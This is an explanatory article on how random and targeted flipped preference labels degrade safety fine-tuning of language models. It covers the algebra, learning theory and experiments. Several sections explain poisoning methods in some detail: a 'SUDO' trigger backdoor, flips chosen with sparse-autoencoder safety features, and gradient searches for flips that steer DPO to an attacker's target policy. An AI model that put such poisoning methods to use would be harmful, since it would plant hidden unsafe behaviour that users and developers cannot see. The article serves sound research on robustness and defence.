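# How much flipped-label noise safety fine-tuning tolerates when the flips are random and when they are targeted

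## What is a flipped preference label, and what makes flips random or targeted?

Safety fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, in which developers teach it to decline requests for help with harm and still answer ordinary ones. Much of the training data consists of comparisons. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a crowdworker or another model marks the safer one. Training then makes answers like the marked one more likely.

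Some preference labels mark the wrong response as better. This can happen because an annotator clicks the wrong button, a labelling model misreads an answer, or someone with access to the data reverses labels on purpose. Two groups of experiments seem to disagree about how many reversed labels safety fine-tuning can tolerate. Researchers who reverse labels at random tend to report a good deal of tolerance, while those who choose which labels to reverse report damage from reversing a few percent or less. The two groups also use the same words for different things, so the terms need defining first.

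### One preference pair, from label to model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks what tools they need to break into a house. One answer declines to assist in a crime, and the other suggests a screwdriver. In safety data, the refusal is the chosen answer. A flip swaps the two labels without changing the answers, so training teaches the model to prefer the screwdriver answer. The flip rate is the share of all pairs in the training set that are flipped. In the paper's set of 42,537 pairs, a flip rate of 0.5% is roughly 212 pairs.

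That set comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour and, at each turn, picked the *more harmful* of two answers. Safety training has to reverse these choices, and a script that omitted this step would flip every pair. Bai and colleagues also dropped the comparisons in which the worker reported only the weakest preference and gave all the others equal weight, so a near tie counts as much as the burglary pair.

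A label is right or wrong only with respect to a criterion. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a user who asks how to become a serial killer, where the answer that complies is preferred for helpfulness and the refusal for harmlessness. A worker who was asked to judge safety but judged helpfulness instead would flip the label despite understanding both answers. The paper also allows pairs in which both answers are safe or both are unsafe. Flipping the label on one of those pairs presumably has much less effect on when the model learns to refuse.

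What happens to the burglary pair next depends on the training method. In the older one, developers first train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)) = σ(score of A − score of B)

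Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at z = 0. Only the gap between the scores matters. If the refusal scores 3 and the screwdriver answer 1, the gap is 2 and the formula gives the refusal an 88% chance of winning. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means lowering this loss, averaged over all pairs:

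reward-model loss = −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected)

With the correct label, the burglary pair at a gap of 2 has a loss of about 0.13. Flipping the label raises the loss to about 2.13, and training then pushes the refusal's score down and the other answer's score up. This push is about seven times as strong as the one from the correct label (0.88 versus 0.12), because the strength of each push equals the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite of the label. A single flipped pair therefore has a strong effect on training once the model has learned the correct preference from the rest of the data.

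The reward model then takes the annotator's place. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, the policy (the language model that will answer users) writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as follows:

maximise: average score − β × (distance of the policy from its starting point)

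The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a second limit, which clips the ratio between an answer's new and old probability so that the policy gains nothing from a very large change in one update. Nobody labels anything during PPO. As Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, an annotator who reverses labels can mislead the reward model but cannot mark the answers that the policy writes at this stage. The flipped burglary pair affects the policy only through the reward model's scores, and only if the policy writes an answer like the screwdriver one that those scores can reward.

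Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the detour. It trains the policy on the pairs themselves, with no separate reward model and, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, no reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues got there by solving the goal above for the score. Up to a term that cancels within a pair, the score of an answer equals β times the log of how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Put that into the reward-model loss and the result is

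DPO loss = −log σ(β log [new / old probability of chosen] − β log [new / old probability of rejected])

Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step has more weight the more wrongly the policy orders the two. At the start, the new and old probabilities are equal, so every pair has a weight of one half, flipped or not. As the policy learns to refuse, the weight of correctly labelled pairs shrinks and that of flipped pairs grows, just as in the reward model. But here the flipped pair acts on the policy directly, making the words of the screwdriver answer more likely.

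Flipped labels can also affect the model before either method is applied. Teams commonly start by training the model to imitate good answers. For simplicity, Rando and Tramèr used the chosen answers for this step, including those from flipped pairs, so each flipped pair gave the model a harmful answer to imitate. They say their attack also works when the imitation data are clean.

### Random, selected and triggered flips

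Flips are random when every pair has the same chance of being reversed. *ROPO* (2024), a method for training on noisy preferences, states as the standard assumption that each label switches with probability η, whatever the pair contains. If η is 10%, software reverses about 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the burglary pair has the same 10% chance of being reversed as a pair about insults or tax fraud.

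Selected flips leave the prompts alone as well, but someone chooses which pairs to flip based on their effect on the model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on about 102,000 safety pairs and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into more readable features, to find 32 features related to safety. They then ranked the pairs by how much more strongly the chosen answer showed the safe features than the rejected one did, and flipped the labels of the top-ranked pairs. For example, a pair in which a blunt refusal was chosen over burglary advice would be flipped, while a pair of refusals that differ only in politeness would keep its label.

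Pathmanathan and colleagues instead rank pairs by how far apart a policy trained on clean data already places the two answers. It is hard to guess in advance which pairs will do the most damage when flipped. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried flipping the pairs with the widest score gaps and, separately, those with the narrowest. All these selection methods need a model already trained on the same or very similar data, and a lone annotator may well not have one.

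Triggered flips change the prompt as well as the label. Rando and Tramèr appended a secret word, "SUDO", to some prompts and swapped the labels of those pairs. When "SUDO" follows the burglary question, the chosen answer is now the one with the screwdriver, while the same kind of question without the word keeps the refusal. The attacker hopes to create a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the secret word (the trigger). Selected and triggered flips are the two kinds of targeted flips.

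The word "random" is ambiguous here. By default, Rando and Tramèr add their trigger, a secret word, to a randomly drawn subset of pairs. Their results call this the "random attacker", in contrast to an "oracle attacker" who picks the most harmful conversations. The random attacker's flips are still targeted. Chance decides which prompts receive the trigger, but every pair that carries it has its label reversed, and ordinary carelessness would not produce that pattern. Pathmanathan and colleagues use "random" both for triggered flips on randomly drawn pairs and for flips without a trigger. Only the flips without a trigger resemble the random flips of the noise literature.

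| How the pairs are picked | Prompt unchanged | Secret phrase added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| By chance | Random flips | Triggered flips (poisoning papers may say "random") |
| For their effect on the model | Selected flips | Triggered flips |

So a reader who sees "5% random poisoning" should first check whether the prompts changed. Honest mistakes concentrated in one kind of pair fit none of these cells. They need separate attention because Wu found that the damage to a reward model can depend on which pairs are flipped, even at the same flip rate.

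### Why a coin toss is only half a flip

Papers also measure noise in different ways. Some report the share of labels they reverse, which is the flip rate. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, tests a training method designed to withstand noise on data with 0, 10, 20 and 30% of labels flipped. Other papers report the share of labels they replace at random. If a label has two possible values and a coin toss decides the replacement, it matches the original half the time, so replacing the labels in a share r of pairs gives an expected flip rate of r/2.

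*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that with C possible labels and a redraw probability p, the share of labels that change is (C − 1)p/C. In an early case, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons of short video clips and assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, which is a flip rate of 5% (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). The two conventions differ most at 100%. Redrawing every label gives a flip rate of 50%, at which the labels hold no information about which answer is safer, whereas flipping every label gives a consistent data set that trains the model to prefer the less safe answer.

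Both conventions are in use, sometimes in the same work. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, has one setting that makes a simulated teacher choose uniformly at random and another that reverses its choice with a fixed probability. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) lists the two as variants of "symmetric noise", which differ in whether the random label can match the true one. So "30% symmetric noise" can mean a flip rate of 30% or 15%.

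The rate at which random relabeling flips preferences is harder to calculate when labels are graded. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses judgments that range from "negligibly better" to "significantly better" in either direction, plus a tie. With four grades on each side, there are nine labels. Replacing a non-tied label with one drawn uniformly from all nine reverses its direction in four cases out of nine. In the other five, the new label is a tie or keeps the original direction, possibly with a different strength.

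A "noise rate" can also refer to flips that are not random. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compare random reversal with two other kinds of noise, each tuned to make the same share of labels wrong. In one, the chance of an error depends on how close the two answers are in quality, so near ties are mislabeled far more often than clear cases. All these rates count only the errors that the experimenters added. If 20% of the labels were already wrong and an experiment reverses a random 10% of the set, 26% end up wrong (some reversals correct existing errors).

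### What the safety measures count, and what they miss

Reward-model accuracy on safety pairs is the share of held-out pairs in which the safer answer gets the higher score. It takes little compute to measure, but it doesn't reflect the size of the gap, so scores of 3 against 1 and of 1.1 against 1.0 both count as correct. The gap does affect the policy. Under PPO's objective, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of refusing over complying by e^(gap/β). With β at 1, that is a factor of 7.4 for the first pair and 1.1 for the second. Random flips shrink the gap well before they change the order, as both Wu and *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) observed. Accuracy on ordinary prompts also fails to reveal a backdoor, because none of those prompts contains the trigger.

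Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer. Both the judge and the reference vary between papers. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model to compare their policy with the model they started from, so 50% means that training brought no improvement. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports win rates against a policy trained with DPO on clean labels, so 50% would be a very good result. The choice of prompts matters even more for safety. Gao and colleagues took their dialogue data from the helpfulness half of the Anthropic collection, and a policy could have a high win rate on those prompts and still help with harmful requests, such as how to commit a burglary.

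Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, is closer to what a safety team wants to know. For a backdoor, it has to be measured both with and without the trigger. The rate depends on which requests the testers chose and who decides what counts as harmful. Many poisoning studies report other measures. Rando and Tramèr used a reward model trained on clean data to score the answers to 224 test prompts; Pathmanathan and colleagues used a similar score along with GPT-4 ratings from 1 to 5. A few dangerous answers can change the average of such scores about as much as many slightly worse ones.

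A model can avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing, so the refusal rate isn't exactly the inverse of the attack success rate. When asked whether to run over a person who is blocking the car, one of Rando and Tramèr's unpoisoned models replied "Sorry, what?", which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Broken or evasive output like this lowers the attack success rate without showing that the model has learned to refuse.

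A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both counts, so evaluations also need to measure the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Bai and colleagues warned early on that too much emphasis on avoiding harm leads to "safe" answers that do nothing for the user. Flipped labels can also cause needless refusals. If a pair contains a useful answer about changing a door lock and a needless refusal, flipping its label trains the model to refuse locksmiths' questions, and a test made up only of harmful requests would show no loss of safety.

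## Why does it matter where the wrong labels fall?

The effect of random flips takes one line of algebra. Suppose annotators who compare a refusal with burglary advice mark the refusal as safer with probability p = 0.9. The remaining tenth is ordinary disagreement or error. Software then flips a random share e of the labels. A finished label favours the refusal if the annotator favoured it and the software left the label alone, or if the annotator favoured the advice and the software flipped the label. Adding the two cases gives

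observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts from the same sum to analyze DPO on noisy labels. If the flip rate e is 20%, 74% of the labels favor the refusal after flipping, down from 90%.

### Random flips weaken a preference but keep its direction

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one response is preferred to another with probability p, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). This gap is 2.20 when p = 0.9 and 0 when preferences are evenly split.

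| Random flip rate | Labels favouring the refusal | Log-odds (score gap) | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no amount is enough |

The refusal stays ahead at every flip rate below one half, but by a smaller gap. During training, some labels push the gap up and others push it down, and a label pushes harder when the model gives it a lower probability. At a flip rate of 20%, the gap stops growing at 1.05 because the two pushes balance there, with 74% of the labels pushing up with strength 0.26 and the other 26% pushing down with strength 0.74.

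Random flips shrink the gap most in the clearest cases. If annotators prefer a refusal 99% of the time, the clean gap is 4.60, and random flips at 20% cut it to 1.35. At that flip rate, the gap cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however strong the preference. A reward model trained on such data would still rank the 99% case above the 90% case, but by a much smaller margin. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that this ordering also holds under a much broader family of flips.

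Most of this loss does not show up in accuracy. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) derives a noise formula for any number of classes that reduces to the sum above when there are two. In that analysis, the best classifier's accuracy on clean test labels follows a logistic curve as noise rises. It changes little at first, then falls steeply around a tipping point, which is 50% for two classes.

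How much a smaller gap weakens the policy's safety training depends on β, the penalty on drift. With β at 1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of refusing by 9 without flips but by only 1.4 when 40% of labels are flipped, so the flips remove nearly the whole effect of safety training. With β at 0.1, the multiplier at the same flip rate is still about 25, so a team that penalizes drift lightly could still see mostly refusals.

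### The price in extra data

The last column of the table uses the rule of thumb that matching clean data takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs. Random flips multiply the preference's lead over an even split by (1 − 2e). At a 40% flip rate, a lead of 40 percentage points becomes 8. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of pairs, so detecting a lead one fifth as large takes 25 times the data.

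Chowdhury and colleagues prove a version of this rule for log-linear policies, in which every answer has a fixed list of features and training adjusts only the weights on them. Their bound on the error in the learned weights is proportional to

1/(1 − 2e) × √(number of weights / number of pairs)

The proof assumes that the starting model's answers cover all the features well, and that the team knows the flip rate and trains with a loss that corrects for it. Ordinary DPO doesn't correct for flips. More pairs help it learn which answer is preferred, but at a 20% flip rate it would settle on a gap of 1.05 instead of 2.20, even with unlimited data.

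The rule also underestimates how many labels are needed when preferences are lopsided, because random flips make the labels more variable as well as less informative. To estimate p = 0.9 from simple counts with the precision of clean data, a team that knows the flip rate needs about 2.6 times as many labels at 10% and 68 times as many at 40%. Learning only which answer is preferred more often takes far fewer labels. Among 100 comparable pairs at a 40% flip rate, about 58 labels favour the refusal on average, and the majority is wrong about one time in 20.

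### The same flips in one place

The same number of flips can have a much larger effect if they share a feature that the model can recognize. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a set of 42,537 pairs. Flipping 212 of them at random moves the preference from 90% to 89.6% and the gap from 2.20 to 2.15. If the 212 flipped pairs are instead the only ones containing a certain phrase, the flip rate over the whole set is still 0.5%, but the local flip rate, the share flipped among pairs with that phrase, is 100%. The same formula applies within this group and gives a preference of 1 + (1 − 2) × 0.9 = 0.1. For prompts with the phrase, the burglary advice is now marked as preferred nine times out of ten.

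| Pairs containing the phrase | Local flip rate | Labels favouring the refusal | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 100% | 10% | −2.20 |
| 424 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 848 | 25% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 2,120 | 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 42,537 (every pair) | 0.5% | 89.6% | 2.15 |

All five rows contain 212 flips, but they differ in how many clean pairs counter those flips on the same kind of prompt. Extra data therefore protects against concentrated flips only if it includes clean pairs on that kind of prompt. Doubling the set with ordinary pairs halves the overall flip rate to 0.25% but leaves the first row unchanged, because none of the new pairs contains the phrase. Adding 212 clean pairs with the phrase lowers the local flip rate to 50%.

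This also explains why an attacker would invent a phrase. No clean pair contains it, so the local flip rate starts at 100% and the attacker doesn't have to outnumber any clean pairs. Experiments have to determine how many such pairs it takes to make a real model stop refusing. The feature could also be a topic, a blunt tone or the length of an answer, as long as the model represents it.

### What learning theory guarantees

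Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, gave the classic treatment of random flips, known as random classification noise. In their model, a learner must find the correct yes-or-no rule in a finite list, using examples whose labels are each flipped independently with probability η. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognize smugglers from luggage searches, a few of which miss hidden goods.

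When each label is flipped at random with probability η, the correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, while a rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with η + (1 − 2η)d. At 20% noise, a rule that is wrong on a tenth of cases disagrees with 26% of the labels, against 20% for the correct one. The correct rule therefore disagrees with fewer labels for any η below one half, and enough examples will show the difference. This guarantee doesn't cover computing time. Angluin and Laird also proved that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be intractable, even for very simple kinds of rule.

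The guarantee depends on the noise being spread evenly across cases, as the paper's own counterexample shows. It has two cases, and the correct answer to both is "yes". Case A makes up 10% of the data and has 60% of its labels flipped, while case B makes up the other 90% and has 48% flipped. On average 49.2% of the labels are wrong, which is below half, but a rule that answers "no" to A and "yes" to B disagrees with only 47.2% of the labels, fewer than the correct rule does. The learner would still get A wrong if every label on B were correct, which would lower the average to 6%.

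Later work therefore sets conditions on the noise in each case instead of on the average. *Noise in Classification* (2020) describes bounded noise, under which every example is more likely to have the correct label than the wrong one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) covers a model that divides the examples into a fixed number of regions, usually with a noise rate below one half in each. The weakest condition is in a theorem in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024), which shows that the best classifier for the noisy data is also the best for the clean data if and only if the noise leaves every example's most probable label unchanged. For preference data, this means that random flips preserve the direction of every preference if every local flip rate is below one half.

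That threshold assumes that flips affect both labels equally. One-sided noise reverses labels in only one direction, as when a careless annotator sometimes marks a refusal as the worse answer but never makes the opposite mistake. Because no opposite errors offset them, these flips overturn a preference once they affect a share p − 0.5 of the pairs. That share is 40% for p = 0.9 and 10% for a weaker preference of p = 0.6.

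Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied the opposite extreme, in which an adversary supplies a share of the examples and chooses both the example and its label, knowing the correct rule and the learner's internal state. They proved that no algorithm, with any amount of data, can guarantee an error below ε unless the adversary's share is below ε/(1 + ε). This limit falls as the required accuracy rises, from 9.1% for 90% accuracy to just under 1% for 99% accuracy.

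The proof considers two rules that agree on common cases and disagree on rare ones, which make up a share ε of the genuine examples. Whichever rule is correct, the adversary adds rare cases labelled as the other rule would label them. If ε is 10% and the adversary supplies 9.1% of the data, genuine rare cases also make up 9.1% of the data (a tenth of the remaining 90.9%). The data then look the same whichever rule is correct, so the learner can only guess between them.

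Someone who only flips preference labels can't change the prompts or answers, so in that respect they have less freedom than the adversary in the malicious-noise model. But with access to the data they can choose which pairs to flip, whereas in the basic version of the model, chance decides which examples the adversary may replace. If a rare kind of request makes up 10% of the pairs, flipping half of those makes their labels no more reliable than coin tosses. This requires flipping 5% of all pairs, which is below the malicious-noise limit.

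*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) extends the contrast to reward models and DPO, again with fixed features. It considers random flips, which a privacy mechanism adds to hide individual annotators' choices, together with an adversary who inspects the data and sets the labels of a share α of the pairs. In its error bound, random flips multiply one term by the familiar 1/(1 − 2e), but that term shrinks as the data grow. The adversary adds a separate term, proportional to √α, that does not shrink.

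If the data cover every direction in feature space, the adversary's term improves to α/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. A rare phrase that appears in 0.5% of the pairs is a poorly covered direction, and it limits ξ to at most about 0.005. The ratio then behaves much like the flip rate among pairs containing the phrase, so an adversary who flips 0.5% of all pairs can raise it to about 1, where the bound guarantees very little.

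Zhou and colleagues also find that when the adversary acts after the random flips rather than before, the adversary's term grows by the factor 1/(1 − 2e) as well, which is 1.7 at a random flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. The corrected loss compensates for the random flips by giving each label more influence, and it cannot exclude the labels that the adversary set. These are upper bounds, so the actual damage may be smaller.

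### Why chosen flips add up

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, trace the difference between random and targeted flips to individual training steps. They use the gradient, which gives how strongly and in which direction the data pushes the model's weights. In log-linear DPO, each preference pair pushes the weights along the difference between its two answers' features.

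At a gap of 2, a flip replaces the burglary pair's push of 0.12 toward the refusal with one of 0.88 in the opposite direction, a total change of 1. At the start of training, when the gap is 0, the two strengths are 0.5 and 0.5, and the total is again 1. The strengths are the probabilities of two opposite outcomes, so they always add up to 1, and the policy's current state drops out of the result:

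gradient shift from one flip = β × (features of the originally chosen answer − features of the rejected one)

An attacker who knows the features can therefore calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins. The attacker picks a target policy, calculates how strongly the clean data would push training away from it, and searches for pairs whose flips would cancel that push. DPO then converges to the target policy when it is run on the altered labels.

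The total shift that a given number of flips can cause depends on how closely their individual shifts align. For example, 212 shifts of length 1 add up to a shift of length √212, or about 14.6, if they are all at right angles to one another, and 212 if they all point the same way. Yang and colleagues turn this into a safety certificate. If K flips have shifts no longer than B, and no two shifts have a similarity above μ (0 for right angles, 1 for the same direction), the squared length of their sum is at most B²(K + μK(K − 1)). An attack that needs a longer total shift than this allows cannot succeed with K flips. Even a modest similarity helps the attacker, since with B = 1, raising μ from 0 to 0.1 raises the limit for 212 flips from 14.6 to 68.

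Random flips partly add up because most chosen answers in safety data are refusals, so flipping any of those pairs pushes the model away from refusing. This causes the shrinkage described at the start of this section. At the beginning of training, 212 random flips cancel about 1% of the data's total push toward refusing, which is twice the flip rate because each flip removes one push and adds its opposite. The flips' other effects, from topic, wording and style, point in many directions and mostly offset one another. Flips that share a rare phrase also add up along that phrase's direction, where few or no clean pairs counteract them.

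Flipped labels can all push in the same direction even without an attacker. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips on Anthropic's preference data with flips that depend on answer length and all add to a bias toward shorter answers. A tired annotator who favours the shorter answer would produce a similar pattern.

Yang and colleagues tested their two search methods on a log-linear policy trained on Stanford Human Preferences, a public data set. In one test they picked 7 of 50 pairs, calculated the policy that flipping them would produce, and gave the methods only that policy as the target. Both methods recovered the 7 pairs exactly, the faster one in about a seventh of a millisecond. The retrained policy was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. This test guaranteed that a solution existed, but an attacker who chooses an arbitrary target may find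 that no set of flips among the available pairs reaches it. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general.

### Where the theory stops

The internal features of real language models change during training, so these models are not log-linear. Yang and colleagues show that the shift a flip causes then depends on the model's current parameters. An attacker can still estimate this shift from a similar model, but the estimate goes out of date as training proceeds.

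Small groups are another difficulty, because the formulas describe averages. Suppose a dataset contains only five pairs about some unusual kind of request, and 20% of all labels in the dataset are flipped at random. The chance that three or more of the five are flipped is about 6%. Among 1,000 such rare kinds of request, about 58 would have mostly wrong labels. Random flips can therefore reverse some rare preferences even when the overall rate is tolerable, although nobody chooses which ones.

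Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training over a limited number of steps. Their guarantee of low error holds up to a flip rate somewhat below one half, and this limit gets closer to one half as the data grow. The guarantee also depends on how well the model separates the two sides of a distinction internally. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours while raising the random flip rate. Accuracy on "willingness to make acausal trades", which the model separated well (18.3 on their measure), held up to higher flip rates than accuracy on "desire to remove safety precautions" (5.1). An instruction-tuned version separated both behaviours better and was the most robust to flips, while a smaller model was the least robust. Two behaviours are too few to show that safety distinctions are especially fragile, but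 the same flip rate clearly does not affect every behaviour equally.

Im and Li also expect their theorem to hold when each pair has its own chance of being flipped, with the average flip rate replacing e. This is compatible with the two-case example from 1988 because their model has only one distinction to learn, and the examples on each side of it cluster around a single direction. There is therefore no rare group whose labels could be reversed while the rest stay correct. They too expect a higher error when an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

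Repeated passes through the data undermine another assumption, that similar pairs share one gap. A large model can tell individual pairs apart by their wording, so it can lower its loss by memorising each flipped pair as an exception. The flipped pairs produce the largest gradients once the model has learned the general pattern. How much it memorises depends on when training stops, which the shrinkage formula does not include.

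Reward can dip even during the first pass through noisy data. Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped. With ordinary DPO, the average reward was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onwards, compared with 0.99 when trained on clean data. The dip came before the end of the first pass, which took 625 steps, so memorising repeated pairs cannot explain it.

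The local flip rate has a similar limit, because it describes where training would end up, not how far it gets. In a hypothetical model with one weight for refusing in general and another for the phrase, the ordinary pairs hold the general weight at 2.20. To reverse the preference fully when the phrase is present, the phrase weight has to fall to −4.39, and only 212 pairs push it that way in a single pass. A short run may stop too early, and a penalty on drift may hold the weight back. A real model might also generalize the reversed preference to prompts that only resemble the poisoned ones, which would make the damage wider and easier to notice.

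## How much safety is lost as random flips increase?

The formulas for random flips predict that performance declines slowly at first, then steeply as the flip rate approaches one half. Several groups have measured parts of this curve in language models, and those that tested flip rates up to 50% found roughly this shape. Their results differ much more on how much performance remains at a flip rate of 40%. In one experiment the policy loses 5 points of win rate, while in another a model loses more than half of its advantage over guessing. Few of these experiments measured safety, and most of those that did tested a reward model instead of a policy.

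### A first curve from 2024

Gao and colleagues published the first detailed curve in 2024, using T5-Large, a small language model (770 million parameters). The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. A much larger reward model labelled the pairs, and its labels served as the ground truth. The researchers then flipped labels at rates from 5 to 50% and used DPO to train the model on the result. The same reward model compared the trained model's answers with the original model's.

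At flip rates below 30%, each additional 10 points of flips lowered the policy's win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The abstract's figure, that 10 points of extra noise can reduce win rate by 30 points, applies only as the flip rate approaches 50%. With 45% of the labels flipped, the policy still beat its starting point more often than not. At 50%, where the labels are pure noise, it no longer did, so training was harmful. These results imply that the policy trained with 40% flips won roughly seven comparisons in ten, so it kept a good part of the benefit of training.

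The other two kinds of noise in the study produce errors mainly on close pairs, and they did about as much damage as random flips at the same rate. Gao and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the rate of the noise rather than its type. But none of their three types concentrates errors on one topic or phrase, so this conclusion doesn't extend to flips that share a feature. A heavier penalty on drift didn't protect the policy and sometimes made the results worse.

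The experiment is weak evidence about safety. One of its two tasks was summarizing Reddit posts. The other used a dialogue set that the paper calls Anthropic-Helpful and describes as part of Anthropic's collection on helpfulness and harmlessness (Anthropic HH). The set may have included some harmlessness comparisons, because its stated size of 161,000 training and 9,000 test entries matches the whole collection. Even if it did, the judge gave each answer a single score for overall quality, and nobody counted refusals or harmful answers.

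### Newer experiments on policies

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, tested a more recent model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At each flip rate, they ran DPO for one pass over 20,000 pairs from Anthropic HH. GPT-4o-mini then compared the policy's answers to 1,024 test prompts with reference answers. The win rate was 84.5% without added flips, 81.8% at a flip rate of 20%, 81.5% at 30% and 79.6% at 40%. Flipping 40% of the labels also lowered the win rate by about 5 points on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose data set, from 60.3% to 55.5%.

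These figures are averages over 10 seeds, with standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points on Anthropic HH. The overall fall is too large to be chance, but the difference between 20% and 30% flips could easily be chance. Only the sampling of test answers varied between seeds, so we can't tell how much the results would change with a different random 40% of the pairs flipped.

Nishimori and colleagues replace DPO's loss with a symmetric one, in which the losses for a label and its reverse always add up to the same number. The best version of their method fell 3.7 points, from 85.8% to 82.1%, while DPO fell 4.9 points.

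Part of Anthropic HH concerns harmlessness, but the judge was instructed to decide only which response was "more helpful". A refusal to explain burglary could lose that comparison, and a policy that complied more often because of the flips could even score higher. The 5-point drop is therefore a poor measure of lost safety.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*. They flipped 10, 20 or 40% of the training labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a set of preference pairs annotated for safety, and added no flips to the validation set. GPT-4.1-mini then judged the trained policy's answers against the chosen answers in the data. They describe DPO's decline as pronounced, but give the win rates only in a plot, without exact figures.

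Their results for unflipped labels show how much DPO improved each model. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, it raised the win rate from 35.9% after imitation training to 73.7%. On Pythia-2.8B, an older model, it raised the win rate from 41.1% to 44.2%. A drop of about 3 points would erase the whole benefit of preference training for Pythia, compared with about 38 points for LLaMA, so a "pronounced" decline means something different for each model.

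### Reward models under rising noise

The most complete data on how safety changes with random label noise comes from a reward model. Afsharrad and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, whose labels take seven values, with three degrees of preference for each answer and a tie. They replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the labels with values drawn at random from all seven, then tested the model on the safety sections of two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Both scores measure how often the model ranks the better answer first.

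These rates overstate the flip rate, as with any random redraw, because a redrawn label here points the wrong way in only three cases out of seven and is a tie in one. The table converts the rates for labels that did not start as ties. Its third column leaves out the new ties and is the fairest comparison with the flip rates in other studies.

| Labels redrawn | Labels reversed | Reversed, ignoring ties | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench safety |
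|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.897 | 0.873 |
| 25% | 10.7% | 11% | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| 50% | 21.4% | 23% | 0.878 | 0.826 |
| 75% | 32.1% | 36% | 0.743 | 0.815 |
| 100% | 42.9% | 50% | 0.480 | 0.398 |

On RewardBench, the safety score drops only 2 points by a flip rate of 23%, then falls quickly. On RM-Bench, the steep drop comes later, somewhere beyond 36%. Safety also holds up better than other skills. With half the labels random, the RewardBench reasoning score falls from 0.804 to 0.619. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences carry a clearer signal. That would fit the theory, because random flips still leave a strong preference favoring the correct response by a wide margin.

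Another possible explanation is that the labels mainly taught a new scoring layer whether to reward refusals or compliance, and a modest surplus of correct labels could be enough for that. The model had already been through instruction tuning and could probably tell the two apart before reward training began. HelpSteer2 is also a general collection of helpfulness comparisons, so most of the random labels were on pairs that have nothing to do with refusing. A model that has to learn the difference between refusals and compliance from noisy safety pairs might do worse.

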